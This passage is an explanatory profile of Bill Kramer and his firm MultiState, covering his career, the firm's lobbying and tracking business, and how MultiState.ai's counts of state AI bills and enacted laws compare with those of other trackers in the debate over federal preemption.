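# Bill Kramer of MultiState: his policy career and his work tracking state AI legislation

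## Who is Bill Kramer, and what does his firm do?

Bill Kramer is a lawyer and a vice president at MultiState, a firm in northern Virginia that tracks state and local legislation for companies and trade associations and helps them influence it. People who follow AI policy mostly know his work from MultiState.ai, the website and newsletter he launched on how states regulate artificial intelligence, and from news stories that quote him.

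Kramer's subject has grown because states have kept writing AI laws while the federal government has not settled on a national one. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump had warned them not to. About three weeks later, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill modeled on ones from California and New York. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described the signing as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules. MultiState was selling the service of following all fifty state legislatures well before AI became a large part of it.

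### Education and career

Most public information about Kramer's career comes from his employer. Conference hosts print speaker notes that repeat sentences from his staff biography, MultiState's *Bill Kramer*, with small changes. Two examples are NC Chamber's *Bill Kramer*, from North Carolina's chamber of commerce in about 2023, and SHRM's *Bill Kramer*, from the Society for Human Resource Management in 2025. The three agree on the facts, but they are versions of one text, so their agreement does little to confirm those facts.

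Kramer earned a bachelor's degree in history at Ohio University. He then studied law at the University of the Pacific's McGeorge School of Law, where he was managing editor of the *McGeorge Law Review*. He has been a member of the State Bar of California since 2010.

Before MultiState, he worked for the U.S. Senate, the California State Assembly (the lower house of the state legislature) and California's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for legislators. The biographies don't give dates or job titles for these positions, so their order and length are unclear. He joined MultiState in 2011 and has been there since.

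### The Council of State Chambers

While at MultiState, Kramer also served as deputy executive director of the Council of State Chambers. A state chamber of commerce is a business association that represents its member companies in the state capital. The Council was the national organization for the chief executives of those chambers, and its purpose was to promote cooperation among the chambers and strengthen existing ones.

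Some evidence for this post comes from outside MultiState's publicity. A September 2019 press release from the Council of State Chambers, *Missouri Chamber Named State Chamber of the Year*, lists Kramer as its contact, with an email address at the Council's domain. It does not give his title.

The two jobs fit together because MultiState also sells association management, which includes acting as an association's executive lead, supporting its board, managing its dues and budget, recruiting members and organizing meetings. Siviq's *Multistate Associates INC*, a compilation drawn from tax filings, shows the chambers' association paying MultiState $463,337 in management fees across two annual returns, the later one for 2020. Kramer therefore probably held the Council post as part of his work for MultiState, although none of the biographies describes it that way. The fees also made the Council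 a customer of his employer, so its press release is a less independent source than it first appears.

All three biographies credit Kramer with building the Council's Policy Center from nothing, but none describes what the center did. The association's later material gives only a partial idea. By August 2022 the Council had renamed itself the National Association of State Chambers, and it published a study of labor shortages, *Workforce* (2022), under that name. The board list in the association's *Leadership* still includes a chair of the Policy Center, so the center appears to have outlasted Kramer's time there.

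The National Association of State Chambers also promotes a Center for State Action, which its *Become a NASC Partner* describes as a network of more than 400 government affairs, policy and political staff at state chambers who work together on shared issues. Outside companies can join the association as "policy partners", and it then helps them refine their positions and get states to adopt them faster. The Center for State Action may have grown out of Kramer's policy center, but that is a guess based on their resemblance, and the association does not say. If so, he helped build a channel through which businesses coordinate their advocacy across many states.

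### Present duties, and what changed between biographies

Kramer now oversees MultiState's research services and advises clients on government affairs strategy. He also develops and manages coalitions and associations, and writes *Morning MultiState*, the firm's weekly newsletter. He started the firm's internship program and still coordinates it. He describes himself as a policy generalist with a particular interest in technology and infrastructure.

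MultiState describes Kramer as an active member of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and Privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state legislators and their staff. He also belongs to the American Society of Association Executives, a professional group for people who run associations. He chaired its State Relations Subcommittee from 2016 to 2019 and became a Certified Association Executive in 2018.

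| | NC Chamber, about 2023 | SHRM, 2025 | MultiState, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Vice President of Policy and Counsel | Vice President & Counsel | Vice President & Counsel |
| Policy trackers | COVID-19 | COVID-19, reproductive health care, AI | The same three, with MultiState.ai by name |
| Bar membership | California | California and D.C. | California and D.C. |
| NCSL task force on AI | Absent | Absent | Present |
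| Law review post | Present | Present | Absent |
| Press that has quoted him | Politico, Governing and four state or regional outlets | The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, Politico, Pluribus News, Governing | The same five, plus USA Today |

His title stopped including "of Policy" between about 2023 and 2025. The description of his duties barely changed in that time, so this looks more like a relabeling than a promotion or a new job, though MultiState gives no reason for the change.

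The growth of the AI material is more informative. In about 2023, Kramer's biography didn't mention artificial intelligence. The closest item was a talk at the Automated Vehicles Symposium, listed alongside talks to the American Tort Reform Association and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Two years later, the biography included the AI tracker and listed national newspapers instead of the *Casper Star-Tribune* and the *Alabama Political Reporter*. Some of that change surely reflects which credits the firm chose to show. MultiState's page is the only source for the task force membership.

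### What MultiState sells, and to whom

MultiState began by helping clients find lobbyists. A company that wants to change a bill in one state needs someone who knows that state's capitol, and a company with business in thirty states needs many such people. The firm has matched clients with local lobbyists for more than 35 years, and MultiState's *Tax & Budgets* puts its network at over 2,000 lobbyists. According to MultiState's *State Government Affairs*, the firm can place one lobbyist to watch an issue in a quiet year, or several across the country to work toward a single goal.

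The firm later added legislative and regulatory tracking, research, monitoring of cities and counties, coalition management, and advice on state and local taxes, according to its own account on the jobs site Hired. It also added lobbying compliance, which means handling the registrations and spending reports that governments require of lobbyists. MultiState says its local monitoring now covers more than 4,750 jurisdictions, and its current list of services includes "Influence Tech Policy". Its newest service, which it calls stakeholder engagement, is building relationships for clients with groups such as the governors' and attorneys general's associations. In May 2026 the firm hired two specialists to expand this service, according to a release from its parent company, Public Policy Holding Company (PPHC, 2026).

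MultiState's clients are mostly organizations affected by the laws of many states. In a job advertisement, *Manager / Director, Strategic Government Relations*, the firm describes them as Fortune 500 companies, trade associations and nonprofits. It also prints testimonials from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Healthcare Distribution Alliance. Filings that Siviq collected show that the Retail Industry Leaders Association paid MultiState $673,319 for consulting across two returns, the later one for 2020.

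PPHC bought MultiState in March 2023 and owns twelve such firms. PPHC's shares trade in London and, since 2026, on Nasdaq. According to its *2025 Annual Report and 2026 Notice of Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), the group took in $186.5 million in 2025, about 58% of it from government relations consulting, which the company acknowledges is commonly called lobbying. More than 91% of client revenue came from retainers, which clients pay in advance, and the group did little billing by the hour. These figures cover the whole group, not MultiState alone, but retainers suit the tracking business because clients who follow bills need someone watching all the time.

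### How a state bill becomes law

Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year, usually from January into the spring or early summer. A few meet nearly year-round, and a few others, including Texas, hold regular sessions only every other year. A legislator introduces a bill in one chamber, where a committee considers it or, very often, lets it die. Every state except Nebraska has two chambers, and both must pass the same text before the bill can go to the governor.

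Many legislatures set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber for the second to consider it. A bill that misses the deadline is usually finished for that session, although lawmakers can sometimes add its language to another bill. Many states let unfinished bills carry over from the first year of a two-year legislative term to the second, so a bill that stalls one spring can resume where it left off the next January. In other states, the bill dies when the session ends, and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

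The governor can then sign or veto the bill. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law in most states after a set number of days. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they seldom succeed, and a credible veto threat can be enough to stop a bill.

In Connecticut, for example, Senator James Maroney proposed a comprehensive AI bill in 2024, meaning one that sets general duties for AI across many uses. It failed because the governor threatened to veto it, according to MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills*. The same year, Colorado's legislature passed a bill originally modeled on Maroney's, and Governor Jared Polis signed it (reluctantly, MultiState suspected). Its start date of February 2026 left lawmakers time to amend it. In 2025 the Connecticut Senate passed a stripped-down version of Maroney's bill,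 according to MultiState. At that point the bill had passed only one of the two chambers and was not yet law, which headlines about a state "passing" an AI bill can easily obscure.

### Tracking bills and lobbying on them

A tracking service follows bills through the legislative process for people who cannot watch them all. In its tax practice, for instance, MultiState gives each client a dedicated analyst who sends updates when relevant bills are new, when they move, and when they are enrolled, meaning both chambers have passed them and the final text is ready for the governor. MultiState promotes tracking by arguing that a client has to know what policymakers are debating before it can act.

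Lobbying means trying to influence legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Outreach strategies to maximize your policy impact* lists a state lobbyist's usual tasks as meeting officials, promoting particular bills, preparing testimony for hearings and tracking bills. But a person can track a bill without asking any legislator to vote for or against it.

MultiState both lobbies and tracks legislation, sometimes with the same people. MultiState's *Marvin Yates* describes a vice president who runs the whole state operation of one of the firm's largest clients and manages nearly 20 contract lobbyists. He has also drafted legislation and submitted written testimony. According to MultiState's *Edward K. Griesmer*, the firm's president oversees the tracking platform and also works with clients on lobbying nationwide. PPHC's accounts do not fully separate the two kinds of work either. They group "legislative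 tracking" with compliance but count "issue monitoring" as part of government relations.

Kramer's job is mainly research. None of the three biographies describes him as a lobbyist or mentions him testifying or meeting with legislators on a client's behalf. But he also advises clients on strategy, which could include much of the planning for what their lobbyists will do.

MultiState's business gives readers who use its AI work as a reference reasons for both trust and caution. Clients act on what its analysts tell them, so the firm has a strong commercial reason to get the status of a bill right. But it also earns more when companies believe that state legislation is too much to follow without help, so it benefits when the volume of AI bills appears large.

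## How did his earlier policy work lead to MultiState.ai?

MultiState.ai was at least the third project in which Kramer had MultiState's researchers track one fast-moving issue across the states, after COVID-19 and reproductive health care. The site's early analysis also drew on older state fights over facial recognition and data privacy, and the evidence links that part of the analysis as much to a colleague, Max Rieper, as to Kramer.

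### The COVID-19 and reproductive health trackers

In early March 2020, a client asked MultiState to research which states were ordering or recommending quarantine for people arriving from abroad. According to MultiState's *Shifting Operations to Meet Data Demands for Hundreds of Organizations* (2021), the firm realized that policymakers and the public could use the answers too, so it built the COVID-19 State and Local Policy Tracker. Kramer quickly organized the firm's internal resources for the project. In about 2023 MultiState called him "integral" to that effort, and it now credits him with the tracker outright.

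The tracker soon expanded far beyond travel. According to MultiState (2021), the policy team updated it daily and covered mask rules, stay-at-home orders, definitions of "essential businesses", emergency declarations, vaccine eligibility and vaccine mandates. The team also used eleven factors to score how far each state had reopened, and charted which legislatures had postponed work or adjourned early. Much of this material came from governors and agencies rather than bills, but the method carries over easily to AI. Staff read documents from fifty state governments, sort them into common categories, and publish maps that let companies compare states.

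In August 2021, Kramer published an article about cities and states turning to vaccine mandates, his only known byline from before 2023. MultiState does not give the subjects of his earlier talks and press quotations, so there is little public evidence that he wrote or spoke about privacy or AI before the site began.

Even less is public about the reproductive health tracker. MultiState says it came after the COVID-19 tracker but gives no date and does not describe what it recorded. The most likely reason for it was the Supreme Court's June 2022 decision that returned abortion law to the states, though Kramer's biography from about 2023 does not mention the project.

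### The launch in autumn 2023

The new site launched around the start of autumn 2023, judging by its first update, MultiState's undated *States Go to School on Artificial Intelligence*. When the update was published, Connecticut's working group on AI had first met the week before and would meet again on October 12, and a Texas legislator was planning panel discussions for October 31.

MultiState said the states were in the "education phase" of AI regulation. Eight had created a group to study AI, and another 11 had given the job to an existing committee or agency. The firm thought disclosure rules were a logical place for lawmakers to start. It cited as an example AB 331, a California bill that would have required annual impact assessments (reviews of the harm a system might do) and notice to anyone facing a "consequential" decision by an AI tool.

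By the third update, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, but MultiState still expected the main debates over substantive rules to take place in state legislatures from 2024 on, as it wrote in *State AI Legislation*. That forecast was also the commercial case for the site, and it has held up well.

MultiState has since retitled and re-edited some of these early pieces, which makes them less reliable as a record of 2023. The new version of the first update, *AI Study Committees Emerge Across States Ahead of Legislative Session*, has an added summary that gives the number of states with "dedicated groups" studying AI as at least 19, but the body text still gives eight. A map caption includes a figure from February 2025.

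MultiState credits Kramer with launching the site but does not say that he leads it now. It says the work of Rieper, its director and counsel for technology and privacy policy, "undergirds multistate.ai".

### What readers get free and what they pay for

The COVID-19 tracker began as work for a client, and MultiState later opened it to the public. MultiState.ai instead offers a public version of most updates and a fuller version for paying subscribers. The firm had published 97 numbered updates by late April 2026, or roughly three every four weeks.

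MultiState's paid tier, ai+, adds a page on each major policy trend with maps and bill lists, summaries of each state's AI laws, a 50-state dashboard, and quarterly webinars where subscribers can ask the firm's staff questions. MultiState does not advertise a price, so interested readers fill in a form and the firm contacts them.

The site's free bill updates also advertise MultiState's older and more expensive kind of service. MultiState's *Track Artificial Intelligence legislation in real time* offers a dedicated expert, like those the firm's tax clients get, and a custom-trained language model. On its home page, MultiState promises to help organizations "monitor, understand, and engage", where "engage" includes lobbying.

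### Who writes the updates

MultiState publishes the updates under the name "MultiState Associates", without an individual byline. The best evidence of who wrote them is the site's sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages and images for search engines. It lists a staff portrait with most updates through late 2025, under file names such as "bk", "Bill MM and AI head", "max" and "kim". These match Kramer, Rieper and Kim Miller, a lawyer on the research team with a particular interest in autonomous vehicles and drones, according to MultiState's *Kim Miller*.

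| First portrait on the public update | Autumn 2023 to end of 2024 (vols. 1–43) | 2025 (vols. 44–80) |
|---|---|---|
| Max Rieper | 18 | 16 |
| Bill Kramer | 16 | 8 |
| Kim Miller | 9 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

The portraits suggest that Kramer and Rieper shared the writing almost evenly at first and that Rieper did about twice as much in 2025. This count excludes a second picture of Rieper that appeared on many of MultiState's public pages in 2025, regardless of whose portrait came first. One update with Kramer's portrait is written in the first person singular, which is consistent with the portrait marking an individual author. But a portrait could also mark the person who edited or presented a piece, so it is good evidence of authorship but less certain than a byline. Most updates from 2026 have no portrait and can be credited only to the firm.

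### What facial recognition taught

MultiState's *Lessons from Regulating Facial Recognition Technology*, from early December 2023, appears with Kramer's portrait. It starts from the premise that states had regulated one kind of AI, facial recognition, long before ChatGPT. Facial recognition software turns the geometry of a face into numbers that an algorithm can compare with those of other faces.

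Kramer, if he was the author, drew several parallels between facial recognition and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Clearview AI had built its database by copying 30 billion face photos from public websites, much as AI companies were collecting text to train their models. Researchers had found facial recognition less accurate for women and people of color, and lawmakers worried about similar bias in newer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already ran the most respected accuracy test for facial recognition, and Biden's order had asked it to set standards for AI safety testing.

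The main legal example was Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which originated when an ACLU staffer noticed that a supermarket let customers pay by fingerprint. Under the act, a company that collects fingerprints, face geometry or similar data must publish a notice and get each person's consent, and it may not sell the data for profit. The act also gives individuals a private right of action, so they can sue a violator themselves instead of waiting for the state to act. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan counted as a separate violation and that claims could reach back five years. Several large technology companies had already paid settlements of hundreds of millions of dollars.

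The update concluded from this history that AI bills would rely on notice and consent, and that a private right of action would be a "particularly powerful lever". The prediction about notice and consent was a safe one. The private right of action has been powerful in Illinois, but other states have mostly declined to adopt one. Washington and Texas passed biometric privacy laws without it, as the update acknowledged, and in 2024 Illinois amended its act so that repeated scans of one person no longer multiply the damages.

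Virginia had lifted its ban on police use of facial recognition and Vermont had loosened its own. These changes partly support the update's remark that states had "backtracked" on such bans, but lawmakers elsewhere kept adding limits short of a ban. In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025) counted fifteen states with laws restricting police use by the end of 2024. On the commercial side, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 23 states that had passed or updated laws limiting mass collection of biometric data, as Jacobs reported in *A growing number of states are restricting corporate use of facial recognition*.

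MultiState later reused much of the same text on a standing page, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, above a live table of bills. The text still describes Biden's order as "recent", so the bill table may be current even though the text is years old.

### The privacy template

MultiState was also following comprehensive privacy laws, which give a state's residents general rights over the data that companies hold about them. In early 2024, it published an explainer on the thirteen states that had passed such laws by the end of 2023. Seven more states passed them in 2024, and a second MultiState article put the total at twenty. Neither article names an author. Rieper specializes in the subject and so is more likely than Kramer to have written them, but this is a guess.

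Most of these states started from Virginia's law. Like its drafters, the drafters of AI bills have to decide who the law covers, what people can demand, who is exempt and who enforces it.

Virginia's law covers companies that handle the data of 100,000 residents, or of 25,000 if half their revenue comes from selling data. California also covers any company with at least $25 million in annual revenue. Florida covers only companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that also meet a further test, such as running a very large app store. AI bills also divide companies by role. According to *Back to the Future, Part II*, a comparison by the law firm Constangy, many follow Colorado in giving separate duties to developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them.

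State privacy laws usually let consumers see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Most also let them opt out of profiling, which means the automated use of their data to evaluate or predict something about them. Minnesota's 2024 law also lets residents question the result of profiling, learn what they could do to get a different decision, and correct the data behind it. These profiling rights already regulate some uses of AI, even though they are in privacy laws.

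Exemptions can undo much of this. State privacy laws often exempt health care and financial companies, or data that federal law already covers. In Privacy Daily's *AI Not The Wild West But Regulatory Uncertainty Reigns Say Lawyers* (2025), the privacy lawyer Dave Stauss described how Steve Elkins, a Minnesota legislator, tried to put language like Colorado's AI law into his privacy bill. The bill still exempted the organizations that make the most consequential decisions, such as those about medical care or credit. A legislature that copies privacy exemptions into an AI bill could end up exempting the same organizations.

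Enforcement has caused the hardest fights. Every comprehensive privacy law in MultiState's early 2024 explainer left enforcement to the state, usually the attorney general, and gave businesses a chance to fix violations before paying a penalty. Consumer advocates wanted individuals to have a private right of action, which would let them sue, because states often lack the resources to bring cases. Business groups objected to the cost of litigation. Vermont's legislature passed a bill with a private right of action in 2024, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, arguing it would make the state an "outlier".

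The Virginia model is still spreading. Oklahoma adopted the same numerical thresholds in March 2026, PYMNTS reported. PYMNTS called it the twentieth state with a comprehensive law, although two years earlier MultiState had already counted twenty. The counts probably differ over whether Florida's narrow law is comprehensive.

### How far the privacy comparison holds

MultiState's *Lessons for AI from the Data Privacy Debate*, from about the end of May 2024, carries a portrait of Rieper, not Kramer. The update's basic lesson was that states will act when Congress does not. Maroney, the Connecticut senator, supported acting early because companies first argue that a technology is too new to regulate and later argue that it is too late to change the rules.

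Another lesson was that the first state to pass a law may not become the model. California passed its privacy law in 2018, but most later states preferred Virginia's approach. Colorado had just enacted the first comprehensive AI law, and the update warned against assuming that others would follow it. So far the comparison has been about half right. Constangy found other states modeling bills on Colorado's, so the law has had more followers than the update implied. But Colorado has since reenacted its law in a new form, which Mintz (2026) described as centering on AI that has a "material influence" on "consequential outcomes".

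The update also suggested that lawmakers might copy Florida by writing a "comprehensive" AI law that applies only to the largest companies. It predicted that they would move fastest where children were at risk. Twenty states had already passed laws on sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people), and news reports about high school victims had pushed legislators to act.

Privacy laws spread without much central planning, but legislators organized early on AI, according to Constangy's *Back to the future*. More than 200 legislators from over 45 states joined the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which the Future of Privacy Forum convened. Despite its name, the group is separate from MultiState. Such coordination could spread a model bill faster than privacy laws spread, although states can still amend it beyond recognition.

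Many of the legislators who worked on privacy also worked on AI. Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado state senator, told the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that much of his involvement in AI legislation began with consumer data privacy, and that he had sponsored Colorado's privacy law in 2021. The update on privacy predicted that earlier fights with technology companies would make such veterans more combative with them. This overlap also meant that a firm with years of privacy coverage already knew many of the legislators who would write the AI bills.

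## How does MultiState.ai count AI bills, and what do the counts show?

Outsiders who cite Kramer's site often use only its count of the AI-related bills that state lawmakers have introduced. KPMG (2025), for example, credited MultiState.ai when it reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 such bills in 50 states. Although the count is a fair measure of how much attention legislators give AI, it is a poor measure of how much they regulate it, and MultiState itself has published much of the evidence for that.

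### From client work to a public total

MultiState builds its total from bills it already tracks for paying clients. Its analysts review and categorize every piece of legislation with help from AI software trained by the firm's policy staff, according to MultiState's *State Legislative and Regulatory Tracking*. They also write a custom summary for every version of every bill. The firm does not explain how the analysts and the software divide the work, or how often they miss something.

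MultiState keeps a separate list of bills for each client because clients have different interests. On its public tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the firm says it follows hundreds of thousands of bills for hundreds of clients and sorts the AI bills into dozens of subtopics. The public total combines all of these, and MultiState calls the result an "amalgamation" of different perspectives on AI. It could include bills tracked for a carmaker interested in self-driving cars and for a retailer interested in facial recognition.

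The definition is deliberately broad. It covers bills that address generative AI, set up a committee to study AI, or fund AI education through the state budget. It also covers bills on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, and "right to compute" bills, which limit a government's power to restrict people's use of computing. Some of these bills help the AI industry. A Mississippi bill about a study task force and a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans each count as one bill.

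MultiState's method note gives no test for borderline cases, so an outsider could not reproduce the total. The method also allows the definition to widen as more clients ask about AI, which would raise the total even in a year when legislators did nothing new.

### Running totals and full-year totals

| Period | Kind of total | Bills introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full year | Fewer than 200 | — |
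| 2024 | Full year | 635 | 99 |
| 2025, to November 21 | Running | 1,136 | 136 |
| 2025 | Full year | 1,208 | 144 or 145 |
| 2026, to March | Running | 1,561, in 45 states | — |

People most often confuse the two 2025 rows. Seven states were still in session when MultiState published the November figures. Its year-end update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, raised the totals to 1,208 bills and 144 laws, and the tracker page now shows 145 laws. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill that the governor signed late in the year, is one of the added laws. The 72 extra bills are harder to explain, since few legislatures were still meeting. MultiState may have reclassified some older bills as AI-related.

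Between 2024 and 2025, the number of AI bills introduced grew by 90%, while the number that became law grew by about 45%. The share of bills that became law therefore fell from nearly 16% to 12%.

By March 2026, MultiState's running total had already passed its total for all of 2025. Some of that increase may come from bills carried over from 2025. According to MultiState, 44 states began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over. If the firm's 2026 total includes those bills, it counted some of them in both years. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported a much lower count from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) that month, just over 800 bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Carried-over bills could explain part of the gap, but that is a guess.

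The March total seems to have remained in use as most legislatures were finishing for the year. At that point, the startup advocacy group Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) still cited "more than 1,500" bills in 45 states. The best mid-year figure for new laws comes from a New York University researcher, who counted more than 100 by July 1, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Dividing that figure by MultiState's 1,561 would not give a reliable enactment rate, because the two counts use different definitions and dates.

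### What became of the 2025 bills

MultiState's most useful publication on this subject is its November 2025 report, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*. By then, states had enacted 136 of 1,136 bills, or 12%, although MultiState printed 10%. The report sorts the laws by whether they contain a mandate, meaning a specific duty, and by who has to comply.

Sixty-five of the laws, nearly half, restrict deepfakes. Most of these target people who make or share the images and put no duty on the companies whose software produced them. Another 19 laws apply only to government, including one that requires California police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. A further 26 contain no mandate, such as Connecticut's law allowing tests of autonomous vehicles.

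That leaves 26 laws with mandates on private developers or deployers, or 19% of the laws and 2.3% of the bills. MultiState classed only five as broad. Four are mainly about developers, including California's SB 53, the law on safety plans. The fifth extended a Utah law that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

The other 21 cover particular industries or uses. Nebraska barred health insurance reviewers from denying care based only on an algorithm. Nevada prohibited utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency, and California required food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human.

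Sixteen of the 26 laws put their mandates on deployers, and many of those are insurers, utilities or health care providers that only use AI. Even the ten laws that MultiState filed under developers include an Illinois act reserving therapy for licensed professionals, which constrains therapists as well as chatbot makers. Describing all 26 as laws that regulate AI companies, as people sometimes do, is therefore too strong.

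The newsletter that announced MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) gives the same counts but contains two errors. It gives the 110 laws without private-sector mandates as 69% of the total, when the correct share is 81%. It also describes all 26 mandates as "broad" at one point, which contradicts the report's classification. By the end of the year, 28 of 144 laws had private-sector mandates, again 19% of the laws and 2.3% of the bills.

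The 12% enactment rate is probably a little low. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce matching bills in both chambers to pass one law. MultiState counted each New York pair as two bills introduced but only one law if enacted, so a proposal that became law could count as one enactment out of two bills.

### Why other trackers get different totals

The tracker run by IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, is far narrower than MultiState's. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed eight signed laws and 55 active entries on March 3, 2026, with matching bills often sharing an entry. IAPP leaves out bills that apply only to government, create task forces, or cover one sector, such as employment. Those exclusions remove most of what MultiState counts. But IAPP is looser in that it treats voluntary measures the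 same as mandatory ones, as it explained in *US State AI Legislation*.

IAPP's narrow list includes Utah's SB 226, a 2025 law with a duty for deployers, but MultiState's list of 26 mandates does not. Both organizations were looking for laws that bind private companies, so even careful readers can disagree about which laws belong on a short list.

The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) at the University of Denver searches for words instead. According to its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, CAID downloads bills in bulk from Plural Policy, a nonpartisan service, and scans their titles and available text for about 128 patterns. Bills mainly about AI go into a "core" tier, and bills that deal with AI as part of another subject, such as health care, go into an "adjacent" tier. CAID checked the patterns against roughly 650 hand-coded bills and dropped 36 patterns that caught too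 many unrelated bills, including the words "bias" and "temperature". It then compares the results with NCSL's lists. Outsiders can inspect this method more easily than MultiState's, though a pattern search can miss a bill that uses unusual wording.

The count in CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* also grew more slowly. It doubled from 328 core bills in 2023 to 657 in 2025, while MultiState's rose at least sixfold. Oddly, CAID counted more bills for 2023 in its core tier, the narrower category, than MultiState did under its broad definition. MultiState launched its site only that autumn and may have caught fewer of the year's bills, in which case its series exaggerates the growth since then.

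NCSL's data suggest the opposite. Its count of bills aimed at the private sector rose nearly sevenfold, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* (2026). The increase was clearly large, but its exact size depends heavily on whose count is used.

Even within one database, counts depend on how bills are labeled. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) broke down 1,033 bills that NCSL tracked in 2025 and put only 10.5%, or about 108, under "private sector use". The much larger figure of 589 probably includes bills that NCSL files under health, housing or education but that still affect companies. In *The State of State AI*, the Forum itself counted 210 bills in 42 states, because it looked for bills with direct consequences for industry.

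Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported in September 2025 that a Vanderbilt University database, another broad tracker, had 1,065 bills active that year, of which governors had signed 219. The total is close to MultiState's, but the number of laws is much higher and implies an enactment rate of about 21%, compared with MultiState's 12%.

| Tracker | What it counts | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
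| MultiState | Anything that touches AI for its clients | 1,208 (2025) | 144 or 145 |
| Vanderbilt | AI bills active during the year | 1,065 (2025) | 219 |
| NCSL | AI-related bills in many categories | 1,033 (2025) | — |
| CAID | Bills mainly about AI | 657 (2025) | — |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that matter directly to industry | 210 (2025) | About 9%, including bills awaiting a governor |
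| IAPP | Private-sector bills that cross industries | 55 active entries (March 2026) | 8 to date |

### The patchwork dispute

Totals like these have featured in the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In December 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that the country already had a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". MRC Free Speech America (2025) quoted him as saying the regimes were often "in contradiction with each other". He cited more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted measures, Webull reported. His figure falls between MultiState's November and year-end totals, so it may have come from the firm, but other trackers had similar numbers.

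R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025) also used a count of over 1,100 proposals, from an unnamed tracking service, to argue that Congress needed to act immediately.

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, used MultiState's enactment figures to respond to Sacks. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) pointed out that only 136 of 1,136 bills had become law in 2025 and that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. However, he read Sacks's 1,200 as a count of 2026 bills, so he was comparing bills and laws from different years. Using data from NCSL and MultiState.ai, he also reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, had rules specific to developers or deployers. Hayden concluded that the states were moving toward a consensus.

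Hayden's figures show that 1,200 bills do not amount to 1,200 rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar result by examining the bills themselves. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025), he estimated that about 40% were not really about AI and that roughly 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. He doubted that more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier AI (the most advanced models). Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), which warned of a growing patchwork, described the vast majority of the 2025 measures as harmless.

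The consensus claim is weaker, because states can share a concern and still write incompatible rules about it. Hayden acknowledges that the laws differ in their definitions and language. Fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. That shows they agree about the problem, but a chatbot company may now have fourteen different laws to follow. Engine argues that the main difficulty for startups is inconsistency across states, not any single rule.

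A patchwork of very few laws could also be costly. A 2025 Lawfare article described a scenario in which several states copied New York's RAISE Act, which at that stage would have required an annual outside inspection of AI labs. Each lab might then have needed different auditors in different states. Settling the dispute would take comparing what the few dozen binding laws require, which MultiState's totals don't show. Adler asked critics of state regulation to identify contradictions between state laws directly.

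### MultiState's stake in the numbers

MultiState has a commercial interest in a large total, as its advertising shows. On the sales page for its AI tracking service, it first tells readers that legislators have already introduced hundreds of AI bills this year, then offers to help them "focus on what's important".

Alongside its totals, MultiState also reports that, on average, fewer than 15% of the bills state lawmakers introduce become law. Its November report showed that four in five of the new AI laws put no mandate on private developers or deployers. In the newsletter about the report, MultiState asked what federal officials were trying to preempt, and why. If the firm were trying to alarm its customers, it probably would have left that analysis out.

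Being open about this low rate also helps MultiState sell its tracking service. A company that learns that 26 of 1,136 bills ended in private-sector mandates has a good reason to pay someone to spot the next ones early.

Counts from organizations that don't sell bill tracking to companies are better evidence. The autumn 2025 counts from NCSL and Vanderbilt were both within 10% of MultiState's November total, so there is little sign that commercial motives inflated it. MultiState's 2026 figure deserves more caution because it was nearly twice NCSL's in the same month.

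## What has Kramer written and said about state AI regulation?

Kramer's public analysis of AI policy is mostly in about two dozen updates published on MultiState's site from late 2023 to late 2025. The updates carry his portrait, so he probably wrote them. They mainly describe bills. Some also predict what lawmakers will do next, but very few recommend anything.

### Three phases

Kramer's broadest account of the subject is MultiState's *The Three Phases of State AI Regulation*, from around the beginning of March 2024. It describes states moving from bills that study AI, to narrow bills that address one problem, to comprehensive bills. Kramer thought states were leaving the study phase, well into the narrow phase and only just beginning the comprehensive one.

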